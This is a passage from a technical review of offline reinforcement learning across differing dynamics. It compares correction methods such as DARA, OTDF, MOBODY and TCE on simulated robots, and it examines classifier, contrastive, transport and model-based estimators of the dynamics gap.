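DARA, from Liu and colleagues (2022), keeps every source transition but applies a multiple of Eysenbach and colleagues' reward correction, which the next section explains. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MOBODY* that this correction becomes ill-defined where the outcomes of the two systems hardly overlap, which destabilises training. Lyu and colleagues cap it at 10 in their code and multiply it by 0.1, so no transition can lose more than 1 unit of reward. At the ditch, this mild penalty would lower the reward for a source jump from 10 to 9 and the pooled value of jumping from 9.9 to 8.91. The robot would still jump, because walking round is worth 6. An expert HalfCheetah earns nearly 10 per step, so a deduction of at most 1 may not change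 much there either.

BOSA, from the same group's 2023 paper, fits a next-state model to the target log and uses it to exclude low-probability transitions from the backup. It also keeps the policy near logged actions. Its weak point is the model, which is trained on only 5,000 transitions.

IGDF and OTDF filter the source log. IGDF (Wen and colleagues, 2024) learns a representation that separates source from target transitions and trains the Q-function only on source transitions that resemble target ones. OTDF (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses optimal transport, which measures how far one dataset must move to match another. It favours source transitions that need to move least and keeps the policy close to the target's logged actions. A good filter solves the ditch problem by discarding the 990 source jumps and keeping the source records of walking round. But discarding transitions also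 reduces coverage. Guo and colleagues object that filters and reward penalties confine training to regions where the two systems behave alike, and that the best behaviour in the target may lie outside them.

MOBODY, the method of Guo and colleagues, learns a model of the target's dynamics and trains the policy partly on transitions from that model. The model rests on the observation that two different robots can often reach the same next posture from the same starting posture, though they need different torques to do it. It therefore has one state encoder $\phi_E$ and one transition function $\phi_T$ for both robots, and a separate action encoder $\psi$ for each:

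$$\hat{s}' = \phi_T\big(\phi_E(s) + \psi_{tar}(\phi_E(s), a)\big).$$

For a source transition, $\psi_{src}$ replaces $\psi_{tar}$. The shared parts can thus learn how postures follow one another from the large source log, and the small target log is needed only to learn what the target robot's torques do. Training also uses two further losses. One pulls the combined code of state and action towards the code of the next state. The other trains the model to reproduce the current state when the action term is set to zero.

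MOBODY then runs the current policy through the target model, predicts the rewards and subtracts a penalty where the model is uncertain. It trains the Q-function on these generated transitions, the target log, and source transitions with DARA's corrected rewards. A final term makes the policy imitate logged actions, giving more weight to those with a high estimated target value.

Guo and colleagues compared this model with simpler ones on Walker2d at half the normal friction. Its predictions had a mean squared error of 1.25, against 1.96 for a single model of the merged logs and 2.23 for a model of the target log alone. The merged-log model was more accurate than the target-only model but produced a worse policy, which scored 41.4 against 56.3.

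### TCE step by step

TCE also generates target-like transitions, but it uses the source log only for states and some help with rewards. It relies on score networks, the core of a diffusion model. During training, the algorithm adds noise to real data, and the network learns the direction back to the original. To generate a new sample, the algorithm starts from pure noise and follows the learned directions in 500 small steps.

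1. Rank every source transition by its distance to the nearest target transition,
$$d(s,s') = \min_{(\tilde{s},\tilde{s}') \in \mathcal{D}_{tar}} \|s-\tilde{s}\| + \|s'-\tilde{s}'\|,$$
and keep the closest share $\eta$, normally 20%.
2. Train one score network on the states of those source transitions together with all target states. It learns to produce plausible postures, including ones the target log lacks.
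3. Train a second score network on the target log alone. Given a state, it produces a next state.
4. Train an inverse-dynamics model, again on the target log alone, to name the action that leads from one state to the next. Train a reward model on both logs, which is legitimate because the two systems share a reward function.
5. Generate a state with the first network and a next state with the second, then fill in the action and reward with the two models. Repeat until there are as many generated transitions as the source log has.
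6. Train IQL on the generated and real target transitions, drawing 128 of each for every update. A small extra term keeps the policy near the behaviour in the target log.

For step 5, Kim and colleagues got an average score of 46.5 under morphology shift when they generated the action, reward and next state together from a given state, and 57.4 when they generated the two states first and then inferred the action. The extra networks add about an hour to the three hours that policy training takes.

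TCE(Gen) uses no source transitions, while a second version, TCE(Mix), replaces part of the generated data with the source transitions that rank closest in step 1. The distance in that step ignores the action, which does no harm when TCE borrows only the state. It is a risk when TCE(Mix) reuses the whole transition, because the source robot may have reached the same posture with a torque that would tip the target robot over.

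### How much of the loss they recover

The averages below come from the totals of Kim and colleagues. The last column covers eight tasks for a simulated hand.

| Method | Morphology | Kinematic | Halved gravity | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled IQL | 22.2 | 33.1 | 22.9 | 27.3 |
| DARA | 22.7 | 33.9 | 23.6 | 30.3 |
| BOSA | 18.0 | 14.3 | 21.2 | 16.7 |
| IGDF | 22.5 | 35.3 | 22.3 | 40.5 |
| MOBODY | 27.4 | 41.4 | 25.3 | 44.7 |
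| OTDF | 35.4 | 43.0 | 32.2 | 53.7 |
| TCE(Gen) | 57.4 | 57.3 | 35.3 | 64.2 |
| TCE(Mix) | 48.1 | 51.9 | 40.9 | 49.0 |

On the walking robots, DARA and IGDF score within about two points of pooled IQL, and BOSA scores below it under every shift. OTDF improves on pooled IQL by 9 to 13 points. TCE(Gen) improves on it by 35 points under morphology shift, 24 under kinematic shift and 12 under halved gravity.

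Wider coverage accounts for only a small part of TCE's advantage under morphology shift. With $\eta = 0$, the method uses no source states and still averages 54.6. Borrowing source states to widen coverage adds only 2.8 points, and the term that keeps the policy near the target's behaviour adds another 1.6. The remaining 30 or so points of the lead over pooled IQL must come mainly from keeping source next states out of the backup and replacing them with generated ones. The value of source states varies from robot to robot, since generating from the target log alone helped little in the HalfCheetah example at the end of the previous section.

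Kim and colleagues include target-only training in one HalfCheetah example but not across the grid, so we can't tell how much of pooling's poor score is due to the source data and how much to scarce target data. The 54.6 is the nearest substitute, and it suggests that source transitions do far more harm than good when the body is altered.

TCE's lead is smaller than it looks, for two reasons. For TCE(Mix), Kim and colleagues tried three shares of source data and reported the best result for each setting, but choosing the best share requires running the policies in the target environment. The strongest competitor, DmC, also appears only in an appendix. DmC, a diffusion method that generates additional source-like data, averages 52.8 under kinematic shift, less than five points behind TCE(Gen), and beats TCE(Gen) on six of the nine Walker2d pairs.

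The hand tasks use Adroit, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom that must twirl a pen or open a door. The source log contains half a million expert transitions from an intact hand. In the target, either the index finger and thumb joints keep only a quarter or an eighth of their range, or the finger bones shrink to a half or a quarter of their length. Across the eight tasks, pooled IQL scores between 14.1 and 50.8. TCE(Gen) scores between 38.6 and 91.8 and has the highest score on every task.

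Methods sometimes score higher under harsher changes than under milder ones. Pooled IQL twirls the pen better when the joints keep an eighth of their range than when they keep a quarter (24.1 against 15.5), and TCE(Gen) opens the door better with the stiffer fingers (91.8 against 82.8). Lyu and colleagues were similarly surprised to find that nearly every method did well on an Ant with severely restricted ankles. A benchmark task's severity label reflects how much the designers changed the body, which may have little to do with how much the task depends on the changed part.

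### HalfCheetah from 0.7 to 4 times normal gravity

All 36 gravity pairs use half of normal gravity. To see how scores depend on the size of the shift, Kim and colleagues also ran HalfCheetah at eight gravity strengths. The source log was always the medium-expert set of about two million transitions, and each target log held roughly 5,000 transitions from an expert at that strength.

| Gravity | Pooled IQL | DARA | BOSA | IGDF | MOBODY | OTDF | TCE(Gen) | TCE(Mix) |
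|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 39.5 | 36.9 | 36.0 | 34.8 | 38.4 | 40.4 | 44.3 | 46.3 |
| 0.9 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 41.9 | 49.4 |
| 1.1 | 50.5 | 67.0 | 41.1 | 54.7 | 53.2 | 51.0 | 90.8 | 95.9 |
| 1.3 | 38.1 | 51.0 | 39.2 | 48.2 | 39.9 | 38.6 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| 1.5 | 32.7 | 37.3 | 37.5 | 36.2 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 45.9 | 45.6 |
| 2.0 | 20.3 | 20.8 | 22.4 | 21.2 | 22.6 | 20.6 | 36.6 | 30.2 |
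| 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 42.1 | 37.8 |
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 38.2 | 22.0 |

Pooled IQL still performs well at 0.9 and 1.1 times normal gravity, but it loses more than half of its score at twice normal gravity and is barely better than random at three and four times. The scores of the five earlier corrective methods also collapse.

The scale exaggerates this decline to some degree. Kim and colleagues score every setting against the random and expert returns of the ordinary HalfCheetah, but a cheetah under four times normal gravity may be unable to run as fast. Even the best possible policy at that gravity might therefore score far below 100.

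TCE's results limit how much the scale can explain. TCE(Gen) scores 38.2 at 4 times normal gravity, so a policy trained on those logs could reach at least that score. If the best score in each row stands in for what was attainable, pooled IQL reached at most 86% of it at 0.9 times normal gravity, 55% at 2, 7% at 3 and 3% at 4. A harder task cannot explain the drop between 2 and 4 times normal gravity, because the best score barely changes (36.6, 42.1 and 38.2) while pooled IQL's score falls by 95%.

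The results for small gravity changes are harder to interpret. Gravity settings of 0.9 and 1.1 are equally far from normal, yet TCE(Gen) scores 41.9 at 0.9 and 90.8 at 1.1, and pooled IQL also peaks at 1.1. Kim and colleagues do not explain the jump. Each setting had its own target log, and the expert at 1.1 may have been better than the one at 0.9. If so, the settings differ in data quality as well as gravity. The sweep also has no run at normal gravity, so it does not show what pooling would score without a gap.

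Guo and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by training an expert in each target system and scoring its return as 100. On that scale, pooled IQL scores 44.0 on HalfCheetah at 5 times normal gravity, compared with 1.0 at 4 times in the other experiment. Some of the difference may come from the scale, because a modest return would be enough to score 44 if the expert at 5 times gravity earns very little. The scale can hardly explain all of it, unless much less is possible at 5 times than at 4 times, where TCE showed that a decent return is possible. The data also differ, as Guo and colleagues used medium logs for both systems. Their 44.0 is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 23 and only three seeds.

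### Friction and the extremes of gravity

Guo and colleagues ran all four robots at 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 times normal friction, a shift that the 108 pairs leave out, and at the same multiples of gravity. The source logs held a million transitions and the target logs 5,000. Averaged over the four robots, their results are:

| Multiple of normal | Friction: pooled IQL | Friction: MOBODY | Gravity: pooled IQL | Gravity: MOBODY |
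|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28.0 | 48.9 | 12.8 | 38.3 |
| 0.5 | 54.7 | 62.6 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| 2 | 35.4 | 45.5 | 27.6 | 38.9 |
| 5 | 16.5 | 31.5 | 22.3 | 50.7 |

Pooling works better at half the normal friction than at half the normal gravity. However, scores can drop sharply as friction moves further from normal. Pooled IQL on Walker2d scores 66.3 at half the normal friction and 65.4 at double, but only 5.7 at a tenth and 5.4 at five times. An engineer who tested only half and double friction would conclude that friction hardly matters to this robot. Ant does badly only at high friction, scoring 7.8 at five times the normal level and 55.6 at a tenth.

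Over the 32 tasks, MOBODY averages 44.6 and pooled IQL averages 28.2. DARA (27.8) and BOSA (27.4) score slightly lower than pooled IQL. MOBODY's advantage is largest under the extreme changes, which is consistent with Guo and colleagues' objection that penalties and filters leave a policy little to learn from when the two systems rarely behave alike. Even so, no method scores above 10 on Hopper at five times normal gravity or friction.

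Each of these experiments pairs one source system with one target. If a company merged logs from five earlier robots, the data would contain several different gaps between those robots and the new one, and a score from a single pair gives little indication of how those gaps would interact.

### Where correction lowers the score

On HalfCheetah at half gravity, with medium logs from both systems, pooled IQL scores 39.6 and TCE(Gen) scores 4.1. TCE(Gen) scores far lower than pooled IQL on all nine HalfCheetah pairs, averaging 5.6 against 33.5, and it also scores lower on five of the nine Walker2d pairs.

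Kim and colleagues attribute this to a small gap between the source and target dynamics. If halving gravity changes HalfCheetah's movements only slightly, the source transitions remain nearly correct, and a method that excludes them loses good data. The TCE(Mix) results support this explanation, since its average score recovers to 33.0 when 90% of the added data are source transitions. At that share, however, TCE(Mix) is close to pooled training and scores about the same.

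Poor target logs are another possible cause. Their appendix says they reduced $\eta$ for HalfCheetah and Walker2d under halved gravity because those target logs were often narrower or of lower quality. A generator that learns from a poor log produces more poor data. The gravity sweep, which used newly collected expert logs, also suggests this cause, since TCE(Gen) scores 44.3 at 0.7 times normal gravity, whereas at 0.5 it reached at most 14.8 even with the target log labelled expert. These experiments do not separate the two causes, so they leave open whether the remedy is a larger share of source data or a better target log.

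The same halving of gravity had the opposite result on Hopper and Ant, where TCE(Gen) averages 54.8 and 52.4, about 40 points above pooling on each. An engineer who knew only that gravity would halve could not have told whether to keep or discard the source transitions.

Other corrections fail under other dynamics changes. OTDF, the best of the earlier methods overall, does worse than pooled IQL on eight of the nine pairs for the short-torso Hopper. On the HalfCheetah with a locked thigh joint and expert target data, OTDF, MOBODY and TCE(Mix) all score below pooled IQL, though pooled IQL scores only 9 to 14.

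This pattern agrees with the main finding of Lyu and colleagues, that no method is best under every shift. Their experiments gave each method live access to both systems, with a million steps in the source and 100,000 in the target. PAR, which lowers rewards where learned representations of the two systems disagree, was the best on walking robots but failed on the hand and in the mazes, where no method learned anything useful. Training on the merged experience without any correction did well on many of the shifts.

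SRPO assumes that good policies visit similar states whatever the dynamics. In the offline results of Guo and colleagues, with friction halved, it has the best score of eight methods on HalfCheetah (109.2) and the worst on Walker2d (−0.2).

Lyu and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between a policy's return in the source and its return in the target. On Ant at half friction, Xu and colleagues' value-guided filter did well in the target and poorly in the source, while Eysenbach and colleagues' reward correction did the reverse. Testing a policy on the original robot, which is inexpensive and safe, is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on the new one.

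### Scores that travel between papers

Many of the baseline scores above were copied from earlier papers. For the 108 walking pairs, Kim and colleagues took the scores for pooled IQL, DARA, BOSA, IGDF and OTDF from the 2025 paper on OTDF. They took DmC's scores from its own paper because its code is not public, and ran MOBODY themselves with its official code. Copying is common and has an advantage here, because each method was tuned for the OTDF paper. But if a baseline was weak in the first paper, it stays weak in every later comparison that reuses its score.

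MOBODY's score can depend heavily on who runs it. On Ant at half gravity with medium logs, Guo and colleagues report 37.4, while Kim and colleagues obtained 11.7. The two papers may differ in their target logs and in the expert returns that define a score of 100, but such differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the papers report almost identical scores for pooled IQL on this task (10.1 and 10.2). MOBODY more than triples the pooled IQL score in Guo and colleagues' results and adds 1.5 points to it in Kim and colleagues' results.

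## How can the dynamics gap be measured from the two datasets?

The dynamics gap is the difference between next states at the same state and action. An engineer can't measure it by subtracting matching rows, because two logs of a walking robot almost never contain the same state and action. Joint angles are continuous, so the source robot's knee may be at 31.2 degrees where the target robot's is at 31.4. Every estimator therefore has to make the comparison indirectly, using a classifier, a distance or a predicted next state, and each of these can give a large value for reasons unrelated to the dynamics.

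Researchers built most of these estimators to choose training data and usually judge them by the resulting policy's score. A high score is weak evidence that an estimator is accurate, because filtering the data can improve the policy even if the estimator measures the gap incorrectly.

### Subtracting one classifier from another

The reward correction of Eysenbach and colleagues, which DARA adapted to fixed datasets, uses two classifiers. The joint classifier receives a state, action and next state and outputs the probability that they came from the target log. The marginal classifier does the same from the state and action alone. Each probability $p$ is converted to a logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 for a probability of one half. If $d(s,a)$ is the share of a log that a state-action pair makes up, and $n$ is the number of training examples from each log, Bayes' rule gives

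$$\text{logit}_{\text{joint}} = \log\frac{P_{tar}(s' \mid s,a)}{P_{src}(s' \mid s,a)} + \log\frac{d_{tar}(s,a)}{d_{src}(s,a)} + \log\frac{n_{tar}}{n_{src}},$$

$$\text{logit}_{\text{marginal}} = \log\frac{d_{tar}(s,a)}{d_{src}(s,a)} + \log\frac{n_{tar}}{n_{src}}.$$

Subtracting the marginal logit from the joint logit leaves the log ratio of target to source dynamics. (Liu and colleagues write the ratio the other way up, so their sign is reversed.)

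Suppose the joint classifier gives a source transition a target probability of 0.2 and the marginal classifier gives 0.5. The logits are $\log(0.2/0.8) = -1.39$ and 0, so the log ratio is −1.39. Since $e^{-1.39} = 0.25$, that next state is a quarter as likely in the target as in the source.

The marginal classifier corrects for differences between operators. If the source operator drove the knee at full torque four times as often as the target operator did, the joint classifier would give those transitions a 0.2 probability of coming from the target robot, even if both robots responded identically. An engineer using the joint classifier alone would mistake the operators' different behavior for a change in dynamics. The marginal classifier would also give 0.2, so subtracting one output from the other would give 0.

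The subtraction works only if both classifiers are accurate, which is hard with 5,000 target transitions and a million source transitions. A classifier that always predicts "source" is right 99.5% of the time. The usual remedy is to draw equal numbers from each log, but with 128 from each per batch, training goes through the target log every 39 updates and the source log only once in about 7,800. The classifiers can then memorise the target transitions and label any unfamiliar transition as source. Subtraction may not cancel the resulting errors, because the joint classifier can also memorise the next state.

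Liu and colleagues found that their classifiers were good enough for training policies, but the team had at least four times as much target data. Xia, Yang and Xu argue in *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a single classifier over the full dataset is hard to train when target data is limited.

In deterministic simulators, the true log ratio is minus infinity whenever the two robots would reach different next states. The classifiers instead output a finite number that depends on how long they were trained and how strongly they were regularised, and this problem would remain even with unlimited data. A score of −8 on one transition and −4 on another is therefore poor evidence that the gap is larger on the first.

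### A classifier that failed on 3.28 million rows

In *Completion-Aware Cross-Fidelity Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Line Bus Holding*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) tried the two classifiers on a much larger target log. Their controller decides how long buses wait at stops to keep them from bunching. The target is a detailed traffic simulation of 12 directional bus services, and the source is a faster, simplified simulator. Because the time between decisions varies, the joint classifier also took the time until the next decision as an input.

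They used the ratio only as a diagnostic. Every source transition kept a weight of 1 in training, so a bad estimate of the ratio could not damage the policy. For validation, they held out complete trajectories from the simplified simulator and complete environment blocks from the target log, where a block is all the runs that share the same random traffic and passenger demand.

The joint classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random target transition above a random source transition, was 0.948 on the training data and 0.452 on the held-out data. All five training runs scored below 0.5, the level of random guessing, on the held-out data. The ratios were also very uneven. A set of $n$ samples with weights $w_i$ carries about as much information as $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$ equally weighted samples, and this effective sample size averaged only 6% of $n$ in the held-out data.

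The 3,284,718 transitions contain less independent data than their number suggests, because they came from 30 combinations of random seed and demand level, each replayed under eight control rules. Transitions from the same simulated day share their traffic and passengers, so a classifier can learn to recognise the day. If Zhang and colleagues had split the transitions at random, nearly every one in the validation set would have had close neighbours in the training set, and the held-out AUC would probably have been misleadingly high.

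An AUC near 0.5 can mean that two systems behave alike or that the classifier has learned nothing that generalises. Here the two simulators did differ, by as much as 8.75% in average waiting time when Zhang and colleagues ran both without holding any buses. An engineer with only logs could not make that comparison, because it required running the target.

The target log also came from a newer version of the traffic software than the final tests used, so even a perfect ratio would have described the wrong version. The same problem arises when a robot's joints have worn since its log was recorded.

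### Contrastive scores

Wen, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Representation for Data Filtering in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed the score behind IGDF to avoid ratios that run off to infinity. One network, $\phi$, turns a state and action into a vector of length 1, and another, $\psi$, does the same for a next state. The score is

$$h(s,a,s') = \exp\big(\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(s')\big),$$

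which always lies between 0.37 and 2.72. In training, the networks receive a target state and action, the next state that really followed, and a set of next states drawn at random from the source log. They learn to give the real one the highest score. A source transition that scores highly afterwards is one that resembles the target's behaviour.

The quantity behind the score is mutual information, which measures how much a state and action narrow down the next state. Wen and colleagues compare this quantity in the target and the source. Averaged over source transitions, the difference splits into two parts:

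$$\Delta I = D_{KL}\big(\rho_{src}(s') \,\|\, \rho_{tar}(s')\big) - \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(P_{src}(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, P_{tar}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\big].$$

Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio between two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical, and $\rho(s')$ is the distribution of next states in each log. The first term compares the states the two robots reached, which depend on the operators as well as the physics. The second term is the dynamics gap. Wen and colleagues assume that both logs came from the same behaviour policy. If they didn't, $\Delta I$ can change without any change in the dynamics, and the two terms can also offset each other.

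Because $h$ is bounded, the estimate of $\Delta I$ is too. Wen and colleagues calculate it as $\log(K-1)$ minus the training loss, where $K-1$ is the number of random next states. The lowest loss the formula allows is $\log(1 + (K-1)e^{-2})$, so the estimate stays below 2 however different the systems are. The score can rank source transitions, but it is a poor guide to the size of the gap.

It may also miss small gaps. A next state drawn at random from a million source rows usually has a completely different posture, so the networks can reject most of these states by learning that a robot's posture changes little in one step. Posture also changes little in real source transitions, so a transition in which the robot lands two degrees further forward than it would under the target dynamics may still get a high score.

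### Distances between transitions

OTDF compares the logs with optimal transport. Let $c_{ij}$ be the distance between source transition $i$ and target transition $j$. A transport plan assigns an amount $\mu_{ij} \ge 0$ to each pair, so that each of the $n$ source transitions sends out a total of $1/n$ and each of the $m$ target transitions receives $1/m$. The best plan minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} \mu_{ij}\, c_{ij}.$$

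The minimum is a distance between the two datasets, and each source transition's contribution to it is that transition's score. A million source transitions and 5,000 target transitions make five billion pairs. Xia and colleagues criticise the method for needing more computation as the dataset grows.

Differences in coverage can look like differences in dynamics because every target transition must receive its full share. Suppose the source robot stood still for half of its log and the target robot for only a tenth. Standing still is the same in both systems, but the target's standing rows can match only a fifth of the source's. The rest must be matched to target rows in which the robot is moving, and those rows receive large distances although their physics is correct.

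The distance also depends on the units of each column. A two-degree change in the torso's angle is 0.035 radians, while joint velocities can differ by several radians per second. Unless the engineer rescales the columns, velocities will dominate the distance, and the tilt that makes the robot fall will barely affect it.

TCE's nearest-neighbour distance does not apply the equal-share rule, so many source transitions can match the same target transition. When Kim and colleagues replaced this distance with optimal transport, the average score under morphology shift fell from 57.4 to 55.6 for TCE(Gen) and from 48.1 to 47.5 for TCE(Mix). The choice of distance affected scores less than whether source transitions were used or excluded.

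Kim and colleagues also checked whether nearby source transitions are accurate by estimating the value discrepancy of those closest to the target data under morphology shift. The discrepancy was large, and much larger than for the transitions that TCE(Gen) generates. Similar states therefore do not imply similar dynamics.

TCE's distance ignores the action, so it is zero when two robots pass through the same postures using different torques. Including the action in the distance would detect this difference, but when a robot is close to falling, a small remaining difference in posture can change the return a lot.

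An engineer with only the two logs could not repeat this check, because Kim and colleagues used a reference value function trained on additional target data reserved for evaluation. The value discrepancy also depends on the next state the target system would have reached from each source state and action, which the source log does not record. The result covers only morphology shift, where the bodies differ most, so nearby source transitions may be more accurate when gravity is halved.

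### Predicting the target's next state

A forward model predicts the next state from the current state and action. An engineer can fit one to the target log, apply it to the source log and measure how far its predictions are from the next states recorded there. If the model were perfect, the error on each transition would be the dynamics gap, in degrees and metres per second.

With a real model, the error also includes the model's own mistakes. Liu and colleagues separate the two with a triangle inequality. Write $\hat{P}_{src}$ and $\hat{P}_{tar}$ for models fitted to the two logs and $d$ for a distance between their predictions:

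$$d(\hat{P}_{src}, P_{tar}) \le d(\hat{P}_{src}, \hat{P}_{tar}) + d(\hat{P}_{tar}, P_{tar}).$$

The left-hand side is the difference between the source model and the real target. The first term on the right can be computed from the logs. The last term is the error of the target model, which is unknown wherever the target log has no data. Liu and colleagues follow MOPO in assuming a limit on this error. In practice, they estimate the limit by fitting an ensemble of models and taking the largest standard deviation any of them predicts.

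Disagreement among the models can serve the same purpose. An engineer might train five networks on the target log from different random starting weights. If they agree on a next state and the source log records a different one, that is some evidence of a gap. If they disagree, the target log contains too little information to judge that transition, so whether a gap exists there remains unknown. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because five networks trained on the same five runs can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

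Wen and colleagues warn that such models make large extrapolation errors when target data is limited. The Walker2d comparison in the previous section supports this, since a model trained on the target log alone had a higher error than one trained on the merged logs. Suppose a model's mean squared error is 0.25 on held-out target runs and 0.30 on source transitions. At most a small part of the 0.30 reflects different physics. Even the extra 0.05 may not, because source states tend to lie further from the model's training data than held-out target states do.

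Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation by Capturing Representation Mismatch*, make the comparison in a learned code instead of in raw states. This is the method called PAR in the previous section. An encoder $f$ turns a state into a code, and a second network $g$ predicts the code of the next state from the current code and the action. Both train only on target data. The gap score for a source transition is

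$$\big[g(f(s),a) - f(s')\big]^2.$$

The code can leave out sensor readings that are hard to predict and irrelevant to the motion, but it can also leave out too much. If $f$ gives nearly the same code to every state, the score will be close to zero for both robots. The code has no natural unit, so a score of 0.1 is hard to interpret until the engineer knows the typical score on target transitions held out from the encoders' training. PAR's learner could also keep collecting target transitions as it trained, whereas an offline encoder can train only on the fixed log.

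### Looking for the gap region by region

A single average can hide a gap confined to one place, such as the ditch. LoDADA (Xia et al.) therefore measures the gap separately in each region. It groups the target's next states into clusters, assigns each source transition to the cluster nearest its next state, and discards source transitions far from every cluster. In each cluster, it then trains a classifier to tell source transitions from target transitions using only the state and action.

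The next states in a cluster are roughly the same, so the classifier compares the states and actions that led to them, which is the reverse of the usual comparison. For example, it can detect when the target robot needs more torque than the source robot to reach the same posture.

A correction deals with unequal numbers. Let $A$ be the share of target transitions in a cluster and $D$ the classifier's target probability for a source transition. The estimated ratio of target to source is

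$$\hat{w} = \frac{(1-A)\,D}{A\,(1-D)},$$

and the cluster's gap is the average of $\log(1/\hat{w})$ over its source transitions. In a cluster with 50 target and 950 source transitions, $A$ is 0.05. A classifier output of 0.05 gives $\hat{w} = 1$ and a gap of 0, as it should, since the classifier has learned nothing beyond the proportions. An output of 0.01 gives $\hat{w} = 0.19$ and a gap of 1.65.

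LoDADA has no counterpart to the marginal classifier, so the operators can affect its reading. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P_{tar}(s,a \mid s')}{P_{src}(s,a \mid s')} = \frac{P_{tar}(s' \mid s,a)}{P_{src}(s' \mid s,a)} \times \frac{d_{tar}(s,a)}{d_{src}(s,a)} \times \frac{\rho_{src}(s')}{\rho_{tar}(s')}.$$

Only the first factor on the right describes the dynamics. If several torques lead to similar postures and the two operators preferred different torques, the middle factor will produce a gap even if the robots are identical.

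Small clusters also make memorisation easier. Dividing 5,000 target transitions among 50 clusters leaves each classifier an average of 100, perhaps all from one or two runs. Xia and colleagues report policies that score 29.3% better than the strongest competing method in tasks with a local disturbance, which suggests that the regional scores contain useful information. The scores only needed to rank the regions roughly in the right order to produce this gain, so their values may still be inaccurate.

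### Measuring the gap in value

VGDF, Xu and colleagues' value-guided filter, comes closest to measuring the value discrepancy itself because it compares the values of the two next states rather than the states themselves.

To compute the discrepancy offline, an engineer needs a forward model and a value function for the target, both learned from the logs. If the value function is trained on pooled data, it may already be corrupted by the contamination it is meant to help detect. Suppose the source log shows a robot landing close to a ditch, while the target robot would land a step further back. Pooled training assigns both positions a high value because it predicts that the next jump will succeed. The estimated discrepancy will therefore be small, even though the target robot may fall in from the closer position and have room to walk round the ditch from the other.

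Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering*, also use values, but for a different purpose. Their method, DVDF, trains a policy on the source log and calculates each source action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average action in that state. A high advantage marks good behaviour in the source. Qiao and colleagues stress that the advantage is independent of the dynamics gap, so it does not measure how well the systems agree. DVDF combines it with an existing gap score such as IGDF's.

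A Hopper experiment comparing IGDF with DVDF shows why selecting data by gap score alone can give poor results. The source dataset contained half a million random transitions from the ordinary robot, which was also the target, and half a million expert transitions from a Hopper with a larger head. IGDF kept a quarter of the source data, all of it random transitions. Those transitions had no dynamics gap, so IGDF had ranked them correctly, but the resulting policy scored 39. DVDF also kept some of the expert transitions, and its policy scored 67.

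Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off in generated data. Borrowing states from the nearest 20% of source transitions raised TCE(Gen)'s score by 2.8 points, but it also doubled the average value discrepancy of the generated transitions, from 1.47 to 3.01. At 90%, the discrepancy was 3.85 and the score fell to 50.9, lower than with no source states. Wider coverage made up for some extra error, so the data with the smallest gap did not produce the best policy.

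### A test that separates the gap from noise

Any of these estimators will give some reading for any two logs, even two from the same robot. A sound test has to show that the reading is larger than what sampling noise and differences between operators would produce.

The engineer should split the data by whole trajectories before training anything. Consecutive rows of a walking log are nearly identical, so a random split of rows gives almost every validation row a near-copy in the training set. Runs that share a day, a battery or a random seed should stay on the same side of the split, as in the bus study.

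The effective sample size is the number of target runs. With five runs, holding out one at a time gives five readings. If there were no gap and each reading were equally likely to fall above or below the baseline, all five would fall above it once in 32 times. Because the readings share most of their training data, even that figure understates the chance of a false alarm. Recording more short runs on different days would help more than recording the same runs at a higher frequency.

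The estimated gap then needs a baseline computed from target data alone. The engineer splits the target runs into two groups, labels one "source", and repeats the whole procedure with the same model and training time. The true gap between these groups is zero, so any estimated gap is error. The comparison is fair only if the groups are the same size in both tests, so the engineer must also cut the real source log down to a few runs.

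Five target runs give only a crude baseline for the estimator's noise, but the source log can give a better one. A million source transitions contain about a thousand full-length runs. The engineer can repeatedly draw two separate groups of five runs, treat one group as the target, and record the estimated gap. A hundred repetitions show how widely the estimate varies at that sample size when the dynamics are identical. If the two groups come from different controllers, the same procedure shows whether changing the controller alone raises the estimate. The target-target test is still necessary because the target may be noisier than the source.

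A low reading needs its own check, as the bus classifiers showed. The engineer can add a known error, such as two degrees of torso tilt, to the next states in one of the two source groups and see whether the reading rises. If it doesn't, the estimator could not have detected a gap of that size between the real systems.

The measurement should also show where the gap lies. Liu and colleagues plotted their classifier ratio along one run of an Ant whose back right leg could turn only half as far in the target as in the source. The reward correction was negative where the source leg moved in ways the target leg could not, so an engineer could trace the reading to a particular joint. A table by region should give the number of target runs behind each reading. It should mark regions with source data but no target data as unmeasured rather than giving them a gap of zero.

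Actions need the same treatment as states. In the bus log, 80% of the actions were not to hold the bus. The final controller holds a lightly loaded bus for 60 seconds if no other bus is following it and passengers are still arriving. Such states made up 3.9% of the log, and the bus waited at least 30 seconds in only 3.7% of them, or fewer than 5,000 of the 3.28 million rows. A gap averaged over the whole log would almost entirely reflect situations in which the controller does something else. The engineer should therefore run the trained policy on the logged states to find the actions it would choose, and report the gap for those actions separately.

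## What does inverse-dynamics error reveal, and what does it miss?

An inverse-dynamics model predicts the action that took a system from one state to the next. Given a robot's posture before and after a step, it estimates the torques that the motors applied in between. The version that Kim and colleagues use in TCE trains on the target log alone and minimises the squared error

$$\mathcal{L}_{inv} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s') \sim \mathcal{D}_{tar}}\big[\,\|f(s,s') - a\|^2\,\big].$$

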